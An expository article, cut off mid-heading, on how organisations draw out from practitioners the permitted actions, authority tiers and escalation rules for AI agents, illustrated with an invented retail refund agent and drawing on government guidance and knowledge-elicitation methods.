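# Eliciting Permitted Actions and Escalation Rules for AI Agents from Practitioners

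## What has to be learned from practitioners, and why it is hard

Knowledge elicitation means drawing out what a person knows about a task in a form that other people or a machine can use. Researchers developed it in the 1970s and 1980s to give computer programs the know-how of physicians, chemists and other specialists. Organisations now also need it because they are handing tasks to AI agents. Before an agent starts work, somebody has to specify what it may do, under which conditions, with how much money or stock, and when it must pass a decision to a person. Most of the people who know the answers are practitioners, who do or supervise the work and have no training in AI. An elicitor, either a person or a program, questions them and records their answers.

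### Agents and tool calls

An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools that change things outside itself. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), finds no consensus on the word's definition, only common features such as some independent planning and action over several steps towards a user's goal. Most agents that companies now adopt are built around a language model, which by itself only produces text. To let it act, a developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it needs. A tool call begins when the model writes a structured request, for instance for the tool "issue refund" with an order number and an amount. Ordinary software outside the model runs the request against the company's payment system and completes the call by returning the result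 as text, which the model uses to continue the task.

An agent that gets the refund policy wrong sends money in error, whereas a chatbot would only have given a wrong answer. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* makes the same distinction between systems that describe what to do and systems that can attempt it.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes workflows, in which developers fix the code paths in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. A workflow, like other conventional automation, can only take steps that someone programmed, and a reviewer can read through its paths before it runs. An agent can use any tool on its list at any moment, with any parameters the tool accepts, so its limits have to come from somewhere else.

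These rules also have to be set early. IMDA points out that agents make decisions so fast that human overseers struggle to stop an unauthorised action before it does harm, and that people who must approve everything grow tired and start to approve by habit. By "unauthorised" it means outside the agent's permitted scope or authority, which includes cases where the agent went ahead although company policy required it to hand over to a person. Someone therefore has to define the scope before any action can be classed as unauthorised. Governments have started to make this a condition of use. The Canadian guide tells departments to consider agents only where decision boundaries are explicit, and the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* includes "defined permissions and constraints" in its definition of agentic AI. The Canadian guide also advises departments to map the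 process in detail and to consult program experts, who are the right people to ask, though whoever consults them still has to know what to ask.

### One action, taken apart

In an invented example, a retailer wants an agent to handle refund requests. Company policy allows refunds within 30 days. The agent may issue refunds of up to £200 without approval. It needs a supervisor's approval for refunds above £200 and up to £1,000, and it may never issue larger ones. Its refunds may total no more than £5,000 a day.

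A customer asks on day 45 for a refund on a £60 kettle. The agent calls the refund tool, the payment system matches the order to the original card payment, and the money goes back. Every step works as designed, even though the refund is fifteen days outside policy.

A precondition must be true for an action to work, while a permission condition must be true for the action to be allowed. Preconditions for a refund include that the order exists, the original payment went through, and the customer has not already been refunded. The 30-day limit is a permission condition, because a refund could still go through after the limit. An action can also be allowed when it won't work. On day 12, policy allows a refund, but the payment system cannot deliver it if the card account is closed.

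The day-45 case is more troublesome because the log shows a successful refund. The software returns and logs an error when a precondition fails, but it does not do so for a permission condition unless someone has built a check for it. An engineer can therefore find many preconditions alone, by reading the payment system's documentation or by trying calls in a test environment until they fail. But testing cannot reveal a 30-day rule that the payment system does not enforce, so the engineer has to get it from a document or a person.

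An effect is whatever an action changes, including side effects. A refund obviously returns the customer's money, but it may also cancel loyalty points, put an item back into the stock count or send an automatic e-mail. The Government of Canada describes a hypothetical case in which a neglected side effect does damage. A service agent is assigned to draft replies in a ticketing system where certain reply actions also mark the ticket as resolved. During a surge in requests, the agent starts to trigger closures, and some clients receive incomplete service. Staff who use such a system every day may well know about the automatic closure, which can't be inferred from the job description "draft replies".

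A resource is anything an action uses up or occupies, such as money, time, stock, staff attention or a quota. Resources need their own entry because actions that are acceptable individually can together exhaust one. The refund agent may issue a £200 refund alone, but twenty-five of them use up the day's £5,000. The supervisor's attention is also a resource, though few companies would think to list it.

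Planning software uses action models, which describe the preconditions and effects of a set of actions in a form the software can use. That definition doesn't cover whether an action is permitted, so even a perfect action model of a retailer's returns process would not specify which refunds to forbid.

An authority tier specifies whether an agent may take an action alone, must ask first, or must never take it. Dayos, an enterprise automation company whose case IMDA includes, used these tiers for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Before launch, the company scored every type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 per cent of tickets, such as password resets, were fully automated, with an audit every two weeks. Another 30 per cent, such as corrections to the mappings between connected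 systems, needed an engineer's approval before anything ran. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. The case shows that three tiers can be enough to sort a real workload, but the figures are the company's own and count tickets, so they don't measure how much risk is in each tier.

Dayos assigned its tiers by type of ticket. In the refund case the tier depends on the amount, so the same action can fall into any of the three tiers. The January version of IMDA's framework lists payments among the irreversible actions before which organisations should consider human approval, but it also describes set-ups in which a person approves only payments above a predefined amount. The invented retailer uses such a threshold, set at £200. Its returns staff can judge whether that amount is right, but its software engineers probably cannot.

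An escalation rule specifies what triggers a hand-over, who receives it, what information they get, and what happens if nobody answers. The last part is easy to forget. Requiring a supervisor's approval for a £600 refund is sensible, but if the request comes at eleven at night and no supervisor answers, the agent needs to know whether to wait, refuse or try someone else.

All this goes into an action record, the structured entry for one action. The action records and escalation rules for one deployed agent together form its specification. Before anyone has spoken to the returns staff, the record for the refund looks like this:

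| Field | What the entry has to settle | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Issue refund | |
| Parameters | Which details must every refund request contain? | |
| Preconditions | What would stop the refund from going through? | |
| Permission conditions | When must staff refuse, although the system would pay? | |
| Effects | What else changes when the money goes out? | |
| Resources | What does a refund use up, and where is the ceiling? | |
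| Authority tier | At which amounts does the agent act alone, ask first, or never act? | |
| Escalation rule: trigger | What makes the agent stop and hand over? | |
| Escalation rule: recipient | Who takes the decision? | |
| Escalation rule: information | What does that person need to see? | |
| Escalation rule: no answer | What happens if nobody responds, and after how long? | |

The retailer's written policy would fill perhaps half of these rows, and those only roughly. It would leave unclear whether the thirty days run from the order or from delivery, and whether a customer who returns two £150 items from one order on successive days needs a supervisor's approval for the second refund. The agent never refunds more than £1,000, but it would also be unclear whether it should turn the customer away or pass the request to someone who can approve it. An experienced returns clerk deals with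 such questions every week and may never have put the answers into words.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Builders of expert systems met this difficulty first. In *Expert Systems*, written during a boom whose expectations they thought unrealistic, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) define these systems as programs that solve problems by applying substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford made much of the intellectual case for them. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) argued that a program's problem-solving power comes mainly from its specialist knowledge, and only secondarily from the generality of its reasoning method. If he was right, the main job was to get the knowledge. He gave that job to a "knowledge engineer", who works intensively with an expert and organises the knowledge gained for a program to use.

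His opening example was PUFF, a program that interpreted breathing tests at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. It diagnosed lung disease using 55 if-then rules. One rule was roughly that if a patient has at least mild airway obstruction and at least a mild defect in gas diffusion, and two measures of lung volume exceed set thresholds, there is strong evidence (0.9 on the program's scale) of emphysema. No textbook contained these rules. The engineers worked them out with one expert physiologist from 100 cases that spanned the range of disease, adding rules as they emerged and running more cases to find errors. The gaps and contradictions this exposed sometimes surprised the expert and sometimes frustrated him. On 150 new cases, the program's diagnoses agreed with expert readings about 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and how closely the severity had to match.

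Feigenbaum reported PUFF as a quick success that took under 50 hours of the expert's time and under 20 person-weeks of the engineers' time. At 40 hours a week, the engineers' upper limit is 800 hours, sixteen times the expert's. Most of the labour went into turning what the expert knew into rules that held up. PUFF was also an easy case, with a narrow task, a willing expert and a reasoning engine that the team reused from an earlier program on infectious diseases.

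Later writers called the general problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, meaning that a system can be built only as fast as people can draw knowledge out of experts. *Learning Linear Causal Models*, a later book chapter, calls it the "knowledge bottleneck", traces it to Feigenbaum's paper, and attributes the problem to the need to interview or test experts until a compact representation of their understanding emerges.

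Elicitation is slow even when the expert is present and wants to help. Feigenbaum thought that much expertise stays private because the expert is unable to state it: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." The usual explanation is that practised skill becomes automatic. A new returns clerk checks the date, then the receipt, then the customer's history, and could recite each step. After some thousands of returns, she glances at the screen and knows that something is wrong. She no longer attends to the separate steps, so she has little to report about them. If an elicitor asks how she decides, she will give a sensible account, but it may be closer to the training manual than to what she does. The builders of expert systems knew from the start that experts leave things out of such accounts, but how much they leave out has to be measured.

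*Design Time and Offline Computation*, a textbook section on how people build knowledge bases, describes a second obstacle, which is that experts in a subject typically do not know how the AI system works inside and cannot reasonably be expected to find errors by reading a trace of its computation. The elicitor should therefore phrase questions in terms of the practitioner's work. A returns clerk won't have a useful answer to "List the permission conditions", but might have one to "When do you say no, even though the till would let you?"

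In the late 1980s, d'Agapeyeff argued in *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* that elicitation may be fairly simple, rather difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. His company, Expertech, had experience of some 2,000 knowledge bases, and he reported that a confident expert, adequately prompted, "will exhaust any knowledge engineer". In one informal trial, 18 general practitioners spent a weekend recording how they diagnosed four routine conditions and found that they could agree on draft rules, though the drafts were far from complete. Expertech sold the software for this kind of work, and d'Agapeyeff conceded that most of his evidence was anecdotal, so his optimism should be discounted somewhat.

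Still, the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because d'Agapeyeff also says that experts can't produce their know-how through an effort of will or in answer to simple questioning. They need sustained prompting, preferably in the setting where they use it. Experts have many checks on their own solutions that they don't routinely mention. Often the engineer learns of a check only when a prototype gets a case wrong and the expert objects, citing a rule about a factor the engineer had never heard of. Something close to this happened with PUFF. Missing these checks is especially harmful when building an agent, because the clerk's unspoken checks are very often her conditions for permitting an action.

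One of d'Agapeyeff's examples is relevant to the refund agent. A law reduced the formalities for estates worth less than £5,000. A conventional program would apply that figure exactly, but an expert at the bank would not, since the bank had safeguards for estates up to that size and might as well treat one of £5,200 the same way. Staff at the returns desk may be similarly flexible, for example by refunding £205 without a supervisor or accepting a day-32 return from a regular customer. The elicitor therefore has to find out whether each limit is a hard constraint, which nobody may ever break, or a soft constraint, a preference that may give way to something else. The written policy will not settle this, since it gives both kinds as plain numbers.

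The clerk also cannot settle alone whether an agent may approve a £205 refund. That decision belongs to whoever in the company has the authority to make it. A clerk who explains that the desk lets £205 through is accurately reporting practice, and a thousand past refunds might confirm this, but they would not establish that the agent may do the same. PUFF did not raise this problem because the physiologist's rules were about lungs, and the engineers could check them against 150 new patients.

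## Deciding which actions to cover and whom to ask

A returns clerk has limited time for interviews, and the retailer could answer some of the questions from a manual or a test environment instead. Before interviewing anyone, it should decide whether the job needs an agent at all, list everything the agent's tools can do, read the existing procedures and the law, and sort the actions by how much harm a mistake could do. It will then know which questions are still open, and therefore whom to interview.

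### Whether the job needs an agent

Organisations sometimes build an agent where a fixed program, or a single well-written request to a language model, would be enough. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose a short document to prevent this, the Agency Justification Record. The team completes it before choosing a design and keeps it afterwards as a statement of its reasons. A task is a strong candidate for an agent if it meets most of these six criteria:

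1. **Open-ended structure.** Nobody can reliably fix the number or order of steps in advance.
2. **Unstructured context.** The work depends on free text or ambiguous material that would defeat rigid rules.
3. **Action across systems.** The task involves inspecting, updating or coordinating other systems as well as producing text.
4. **Evaluable progress.** The agent or a supervisor can see that the work is going wrong before it does harm.
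5. **Bounded risk.** The team can state limits before launch, such as approval gates, rate limits or a restriction to reversible actions.
6. **Advantage over the baseline.** The team commits in advance to a measurable improvement that would justify the extra complexity.

Arora and colleagues' main example is a system that prepares hospital patients for discharge. One agent reconciles the patient's medication lists, another deals with insurers and outpatient bookings, and a third drafts the patient's instructions. An orchestrator agent divides up the work and passes unresolved conflicts to clinical staff. The system meets all six criteria. For the sixth, the hospital would have to see discharge delays and medication errors fall by at least 20 per cent over 90 patient episodes. Nobody can check this before the system exists, but setting the threshold in advance makes it harder to call any result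 a success later. Arora and colleagues also assess an agent for reviewing software code. They reject it because the steps are largely predictable, the input is structured, the agent would only read from the code repository, and the projected gain is small. They recommend a simpler set-up built on a prompted model instead.

The record also lists conditions that rule out an agent regardless of how many criteria are met: a fixed workflow already performs adequately, nobody can verify the outcomes, the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or the team wants several agents because the design looks neat. Read literally, the high-stakes condition would also rule out the hospital system, since a wrong discharge can injure someone. The example passes only if the condition applies to what the agents may do without a clinician. Arora and colleagues do not specify this, so a team using the record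 would have to decide how to interpret the condition.

The same ambiguity applies to the refund agent, because IMDA counts payments as irreversible. The condition about fixed workflows is a more serious objection to using an agent, since an ordinary web form could handle a £40 refund on day 12 with a valid order number. The case for an agent rests on other requests, such as those involving a kettle that was a gift, an order returned half complete, or a parcel that the courier says it delivered. The retailer could read a few hundred past requests and count how many fit the form. If nine in ten do, it should probably build the form and leave the rest to staff. The rest of this example assumes that far fewer do.

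### Listing what the tools allow

The list of actions should start from the agent's tools, because a job description covers only what somebody expects the agent to do. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions it can take, from its autonomy, its freedom to decide when and how to act. The action-space depends mainly on the tools. Telling the refund agent to follow a written procedure reduces its autonomy, but the list should still include every action its tools make possible.

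The retailer's payment tool may turn out to issue partial refunds and store credit, and to send money to a different card from the one that paid. The order tool finds orders, but it may also change an address or correct a delivery date. Correcting dates is dangerous in combination with refunds, because the agent could move a day-45 return inside the 30-day limit and then refund it, and each log entry would look normal. Arora and colleagues would have the specification forbid conflicting combinations of tools and require a check, by a person or by fixed software, before any later step that changes something. The retailer could more simply remove the agent's access to the date function. IMDA likewise advises giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires.

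Security specialists call this principle least privilege, and it is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked industry how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need, in a draft for public comment titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The difficulty is greatest for agents that operate a computer and browser as a person would. IMDA notes that these agents can do anything a person could do there. They therefore have no short list of tools, and the elicitor would have to work from the websites and screens they can reach.

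A list built from the agent's tools will also miss refusals. An agent that refuses a refund doesn't call a payment tool. It tells the customer no or does nothing, and the customer may lose money as a result. The elicitor has to add refusals by hand.

### What documents contain and what only people know

Procedures, contracts and regulations come next. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Australian research agency CSIRO, offers a method for separating what an elicitor can find in these documents from what only people can supply. Context engineering means choosing and arranging the information that a language model receives while it works. The method starts from constraints, which the paper defines as anything in an AI system's surroundings that guides, restricts or evaluates what the system does. The first stage, constraint identification, covers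 only the task at hand, so that nobody tries to describe the whole business.

They sort constraints in several ways. A constraint is explicit if somebody has written it down, and implicit if it exists only in practice or professional judgement. It may be known before the task starts or arise while the system runs. It may also be hard or soft, in the sense already given. Constraints come from four sources:

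- **Technical** constraints come from the limits of the software.
- **Regulatory** constraints come from law.
- **Institutional** constraints come from an organisation's own roles and procedures.
- **Normative** constraints come from professional judgement and accepted practice.

The cases in the paper don't divide neatly between the first three kinds, found in documents, and the fourth, found in people's heads. One case concerns Studitory, an online platform that marks practice answers for a school-leaving examination in New South Wales. The syllabus and the official glossary of instruction words such as "analyse" were explicit. Part of the teachers' judgement was also explicit, because the examination authority had already described what answers at each level look like. The researchers held regular discussions with teachers and visited schools and tutoring centres to learn the rest, including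 common misconceptions, how much evidence of understanding is enough, and when an answer deserves partial credit. Some judgements remained hard to capture even then, such as what the density of technical terms in a paragraph reveals about a student's understanding.

Relying on records of past decisions instead of interviews is risky because the decisions may be inconsistent. In another of the cases, an Australian audit office used its past assessments to build a model that would predict which of 128 local councils were heading for financial distress. The first model exposed inconsistencies in how auditors had applied the criteria across councils and years. On review, the auditors found that they had been combining two different problems, a current shortage of cash and unsustainable finances, and they revised the criteria. The retailer's refund history could mislead in the same way if it mixes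 the decisions of a strict supervisor with those of a lenient one. It is still worth reading to find unexplained patterns to ask about in interviews.

There is little evidence for the method. All three cases, the third of which was in healthcare, were the researchers' own projects with partners, and none was compared with a project that didn't use the method. The systems produced marks, care plans and predictions, so the cases did not test what happens when an agent acts on an incorrect constraint. Xu and colleagues report that the model and auditors agreed more closely after the revision, but they give no figure.

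Their sorting is still useful at the returns desk. The elicitor goes through the returns policy, the payment provider's documentation and consumer law, notes where each rule came from, and asks the clerk about any gaps, such as which date starts the 30 days. A rule's source also indicates who could change it. Xu and colleagues observed that the experts in their cases could change only the institutional constraints. A retailer may relax its own 30-day limit, but no one at the company can remove any legal right customers have to a refund on faulty goods after that.

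### Sorting actions by reversibility and cost of error

IMDA treats risk as a function of how likely an error is and how bad it would be. Severity depends on such things as how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can reverse the change. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to outside material that an attacker could have planted. A first sorting for the refund agent might look like this:

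| Action | Can staff undo it? | What a mistake costs | Provisional authority tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | There is no change to undo | A breach of privacy, if the wrong person sees the details | Acts alone |
| Issue a refund | Only if the customer returns the money | The amount, and more if a fraudster tries again | Depends on the amount |
| Refuse a refund | Yes, if the customer complains | The customer goes without money the company owes | Asks first in unclear cases |
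| E-mail a customer | No | A promise the company may have to keep | Acts alone with standard texts, otherwise asks first |
| Correct a delivery date | Yes, if someone notices | Late returns pass as timely ones | Never |

These are an elicitor's guesses, useful mainly for deciding where to spend interview time. Discussing order lookups takes a few minutes, while refunds and refusals may take several sessions. An engineer can often tell whether a system has an undo function, but the people who deal with the customer afterwards are the ones to ask whether undoing an action repairs the damage.

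A table like this also treats every instance of an action alike. IMDA suggests human approval for atypical behaviour as well, such as when an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. The equivalent at the returns desk might be a third refund to the same address in a week. The clerk has to say what counts as unusual, and the exact thresholds are set later.

Arora and colleagues provide a second document for recording the results, the Agentic Delegation Policy. It has six parts, and the hospital example fills them roughly as follows:

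| Part | What it settles | Entry for the discharge system |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The goal, what counts as success, and when to stop trying | Resolve or escalate every medication discrepancy and get a clinician's sign-off; stop if chart data stay missing for two hours, a system is down or a clinician overrides |
| Authority | Which actions fall into which tier | Alone: read the chart, compare medication lists, retrieve scheduling. With approval: discharge instructions, as a draft for the clinician. Never: sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient, change standing medication orders |
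| Information and memory | Which sources to trust, what to keep and for how long | Delete the details when the episode of care closes; keep only anonymised patterns |
| Coordination | When to ask, hand over or escalate | Take unresolved conflicts to a clinician after N attempts; hand over to the on-call clinician if a time limit passes |
| Assurance | Monitoring, logs and tests against attack | Log every access to data; test with discharge notes that contain hostile instructions |
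| Evolution | What to check again after a change | After a model upgrade, retest all tier boundaries and escalation conditions and get clinical sign-off |

The paper's three tiers, autonomous, advisory and prohibited, match the authority tiers used for the refund agent. A filled-in form can still leave a lot open. The coordination entry, for example, gives no value for N. Elsewhere in the paper, the same policy sends conflicts between the medication and insurance agents to a clinician instead of letting the system resolve them, so it is unclear whether the N attempts should happen at all. The entry also has no provision for when the on-call clinician is busy with an emergency. Ward staff could probably settle all of this in an hour.

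The policy covers memory, testing and upgrades, which an action record leaves out. It has no separate fields for each action's preconditions, effects and resources, so the retailer would need both documents. The retailer should also treat the proposal as a draft. Arora and colleagues consulted two senior professionals while developing it, one with experience of agentic enterprise systems and one from healthcare, and illustrated it with their two examples. Nobody has tested either document in use, and Arora and colleagues name such a test as the next step.

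### Choosing the practitioners

Front-line staff are the obvious people to ask first. A clerk knows what customers actually ask for, which steps staff skip, and what else changes when she presses the refund button, but she doesn't see what happens to a difficult case after she passes it on. The supervisor who receives escalated cases knows how they end and which ones should never have reached her. However, the supervisor can't reliably judge how common these cases are, because she doesn't see the routine requests.

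Compliance staff can say which limits come from law or the company's auditors and which are habits that somebody wrote down. They are also likely to know about rare events that a clerk may never have seen, such as a refund that was part of a money-laundering scheme. Without them, the elicitor may record a hard constraint as a soft one because clerks have always bent it without consequences so far.

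The people harmed by errors are the easiest to forget, since most of them don't work for the company. They include customers the desk wrongly refused and cardholders whose money went to someone else. A clerk hears from the customers who complain and rarely from those who give up, so the desk tends to underestimate the harm done by wrong refusals. Arora and colleagues want the specification to state what recourse people have when an agent errs, and a customer who has tried to reverse a refusal can judge whether that recourse would work.

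Official guidance is of limited help here. In IMDA's illustration of who does what, leaders define the permitted uses, product teams define the requirements, and employees who use the agent attend training, follow the policies and report problems. No one is responsible for supplying the working rules, so a retailer that copied the scheme would have to add that task and give the clerk paid time for it.

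One person from each group is probably too few. In the healthcare case, Xu and colleagues found that even clinicians in the same discipline could disagree about a patient, because they had treated different patients before. Two clerks from different branches may likewise disagree about whether a gift receipt is enough. The elicitor should record both answers, because the disagreement shows where the company has no settled rule. Neither paper gives evidence on how many people are enough. For the actions where errors would do the most harm, a reasonable rule of thumb is to add interviews until new interviewees stop contradicting earlier ones.

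### Who may permit what practitioners describe

IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent greater permissions than they hold themselves, and that the organisation should record each delegation clearly. A clerk whose formal limit is £200 therefore has no authority to let an agent pay a £205 refund without a supervisor, even if she has often approved such refunds herself.

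The rule sets an upper limit on what the agent may do, and often the agent should be allowed less. In August 2026 NIST warned against handing a person's permissions to an agent unchanged. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of the warning, NIST's reason is that an agent can work across many tools and data sources in a short time, and may access or delete things nobody had in mind. For example, a supervisor who can approve refunds up to £1,000 might approve ten a day and would notice if they all went to one address, but an agent with the same authority could issue hundreds before anyone looked.

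Asking a person to approve each step does not solve this. NIST and IMDA both expect people who face a stream of requests to start approving them by reflex. As an alternative, NIST points to a "flight plan", a range of actions that someone approves in advance, and a mechanism that stops the agent if it leaves that range. The retailer's specification could serve as such a plan, as long as someone with the necessary authority has approved each entry.

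A practical way to ensure this is to name two people in every entry of an action record, the person who described the practice and the person who permits the agent to follow it. The clerk's name goes beside "the desk accepts £205". The returns manager then decides whether to keep the agent's limit at £200 or change it, and signs for the decision. Compliance staff can object on legal grounds. On the technical side, Booth and colleagues ask how to bind an agent's identity to a human's so that each approval can be traced to a particular person.

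In October 2026, after receiving more than 600 responses to its questions, NIST published ten tenets for agent identity. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, an agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should be involved when the stakes are higher. The tenets also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. For the retailer, this means keeping the £200 limit in software outside the language model, so that a customer cannot persuade the agent to raise it. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet.

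Sometimes the manager will refuse to permit something the clerks do every day. She may not have known about the £205 refunds, or may have known but preferred not to officially approve them. The retailer's staff then have to decide before launch whether to allow the practice. Otherwise the agent will turn away customers a clerk would have served, or it will continue a practice that nobody has accepted responsibility for.

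## Interviewing practitioners and recovering what they leave out

A manager can't decide whether the agent may follow a practice such as the £205 refunds until someone hears about it. A clerk is unlikely to mention it if the elicitor only asks her to describe her job, so most interview methods focus on something more specific, such as a rule, a past case, or a refund she is processing during the interview. Each method fills some rows of the action record well and leaves others nearly empty.

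### The structured interview

In a structured interview, the elicitor plans the questions and keeps the conversation to them. In the template from Shadbolt's *Eliciting Expertise*, the practitioner first takes about ten minutes to outline the task, covering the possible outcomes, the factors that determine the outcome, and the main rules connecting factors to outcomes. The elicitor then asks when each rule applies and when it doesn't. The answers tend to reveal further rules, which the elicitor goes through in the same way until the practitioner has nothing to add.

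Shadbolt advises elicitors to keep to a small set of follow-up questions, because the answers are then easier to turn into rules. Adapted to the returns desk, they look like this:

| Type of question | At the returns desk | What the answer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| A typical case, or the latest one | "Tell me about the last refund you handled." | Parameters and the order of the steps |
| Why? | "Why did you look at her past orders?" | The rule behind a step, often a permission condition |
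| How? | "How do you check that the parcel came back?" | Smaller steps and preconditions |
| When, and always? | "Do you always refuse after 30 days?" | Exceptions, and whether a constraint is hard or soft |
| What else could you do? | "What can you offer instead of a refund?" | Other actions, each of which needs its own record |
| What if it were otherwise? | "What if he had no receipt?" | Permission conditions and escalation triggers |
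| An unusual case | "What is the oddest return you or a colleague has had?" | Rare triggers and special procedures |

In an interview that Shadbolt reproduces, a geologist says he would look at a rock's grain size, which is only a step in a procedure. When the interviewer asks why, he explains that coarse crystals mean the rock cooled slowly, deep underground, which gives the interviewer a rule that a program can use.

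Shadbolt reports that experts often make a valid decision and then give a spurious justification for it, so answers to "why" need some suspicion. A clerk who refuses a coat return because the tag looks reattached may say that the purchase was over 30 days old, since that is easier to defend. If the elicitor writes down only that reason, the agent will accept a coat with a similar tag on day 12. One way to check is to change the facts and ask whether she would have accepted the same coat on day 12.

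These questions work well for finding permission conditions, preconditions and the boundaries between authority tiers. They don't cover an action's side effects or the resources it uses, so the elicitor has to add questions such as "What else happens when you press refund?" and "What do you run short of on a busy day?"

Surgical educators use a different list. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, asked six trauma surgeons about an emergency airway operation: its goal, the equipment, the main steps, the conditions for each alternative decision, the standards for success, and the indications and contraindications. A contraindication is a reason not to do something that the surgeon could physically do, so it closely resembles a permission condition. The retailer could likewise ask, "When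 should nobody issue this refund?"

### Going back over one real case

In the Critical Decision Method, a practitioner and an elicitor go over one real incident several times. A clerk asked how she handles awkward returns in general will describe what she thinks she usually does. The method belongs to cognitive task analysis, a family of techniques for finding out what skilled people notice, know and decide as they work. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) provides forms for a shortened version, which consists of the first four passes below. The full method adds the fifth.

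1. The practitioner tells the story of a recent problem: when it happened, what she had to achieve, and what she did step by step.
2. The elicitor builds a timeline of the events.
3. They go through the timeline together, and the practitioner corrects it and adds to it.
4. They go through it again, one entry at a time, and the elicitor asks what information she needed, where she got it, how the case compared with typical ones, and whether she consulted any guidance, trusted it or modified it.
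5. The elicitor changes details of the case and asks what she would have done then.

Suppose a clerk chooses to describe the return of a £150 coffee machine. In her first account, a man brought it back, she rang her supervisor, and he got his money. The amount was within her limit, so the written policy does not explain the call. According to the timeline, she rang at 14:15 and the supervisor answered at 14:40. While correcting the timeline, she remembers that she had first checked whether another branch had already refunded the order. On the next pass, she explains that she rang because the name on the man's bank card did not match the name on the order, and that the supervisor wanted to know the amount, the two names and whether the serial number was right. The elicitor then asks what she would have done if nobody had answered by closing time, and she says she would have offered store credit.

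This one case shows when to escalate, what information the supervisor needs, and, provisionally, what happens if nobody responds. Structured interviews often miss these details because people remember waiting for a supervisor as something that happened one afternoon, and seldom think of it as a rule. But the elicitor can't tell from one case how often names fail to match, or whether another clerk would have rung. People also tend to choose dramatic incidents, so ordinary refunds may never come up.

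*Designing for implementation*, a study of how hospital trauma staff in Alberta screen patients for partner violence, used the Critical Decision Method for critical or atypical cases and Applied Cognitive Task Analysis for routine ones.

### A lighter method for routine work

Commoncog's *an easier method for extracting tacit knowledge* points out that the Critical Decision Method suits researchers whose clients pay for months of analysis, but not people with less time. Laura Militello and Robert Hutton published an easier alternative, Applied Cognitive Task Analysis, in 1998 after two years of work funded by a US Navy research centre. It has four parts. First, the practitioner breaks the task into about three to six steps and marks those that need judgement. The elicitor then asks about those steps using a set of questions called the knowledge audit. Next, the practitioner works through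 a made-up scenario and explains her assessment at each point. Finally, the elicitor makes a table of the difficult judgements, listing why each is difficult, the cues experienced people use, and the errors newcomers make.

The knowledge audit is probably the most useful part for a permission list. Hoffman's version asks about times when the practitioner disagreed with what the equipment indicated, improvised, or noticed something wrong. At the returns desk, the first question becomes "When did the screen let you pay, and you didn't?", and the answers are permission conditions. Answers about improvising show which constraints are flexible, and the things the clerk noticed were wrong are candidates for escalation triggers.

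The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, from two surgical societies, lists prompts for experts that cover errors they have made or seen and common reasons for repeat operations. An interviewer could similarly ask a clerk which refunds come back to her a week later. This is a good way to find side effects, such as loyalty points that the system cancelled by mistake.

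The knowledge audit elicits stories about skill, so it tends to miss dull conditions that everyone takes for granted, such as the requirement that the order exist. It is better at finding rules that nobody would put in a manual. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting the floors she could see of a building towards the city centre. If she couldn't see the tenth floor by ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch.

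Hoffman also thinks that everyone who works in a complex setting knows things that the official procedures leave out, and that much of this knowledge departs from what they are supposed to do. The retailer's action records name the person who described each practice, so a clerk who admits to paying £205 without a supervisor is giving her employer written evidence against herself. The returns manager should agree before the first interview not to discipline anyone for what they describe. If that doesn't reassure the clerks, the elicitor can identify them by role and branch and keep the names separately.

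### Thinking aloud and teaching back

Shadbolt notes that interviews recover only what practitioners can put into words, so they miss much of what has become automatic. Thinking aloud brings the elicitor closer to the work. The practitioner comments while handling a case, and the elicitor records the session and looks for rules in the transcript. Alternatively, a colleague can give the running commentary, or the practitioner can comment afterwards on a recording. One of these methods would suit the returns desk better, since a clerk can hardly say that a customer seems nervous while the customer is listening.

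For this method, Shadbolt requires an elicitor who already knows enough about the work to follow it, and recommends one or two short practice sessions because people have to learn to talk while they work. The actual sessions are long, so the elicitor can cover only a few cases and should choose representative ones. Clerks could help with that choice by first sorting past requests into types.

Thinking aloud works well for filling in the rows for parameters, preconditions and effects, because the elicitor sees which fields the clerk types in, what she checks and what changes on the screen. It misses anything that doesn't happen during the session. If nobody brings back a kettle on day 45, the clerk has no reason to mention what she would do about it.

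In teach-back, the elicitor explains to the practitioner what she has understood, and the practitioner corrects her. Shadbolt credits the technique to Johnson and Johnson (1987). The elicitor might say, "So on day 31 I turn the customer away", and the clerk might reply, "Not if the parcel arrived late." They have now settled whether the desk, in practice, counts the 30 days from the order or from delivery. Teach-back can correct any row of the record, but it isn't a good way to find an action or condition that neither person has mentioned. Some people will also agree with a reasonable-sounding summary out of politeness, so it is better to teach back a concrete case than to read out a list of rules.

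### Which technique brings out more

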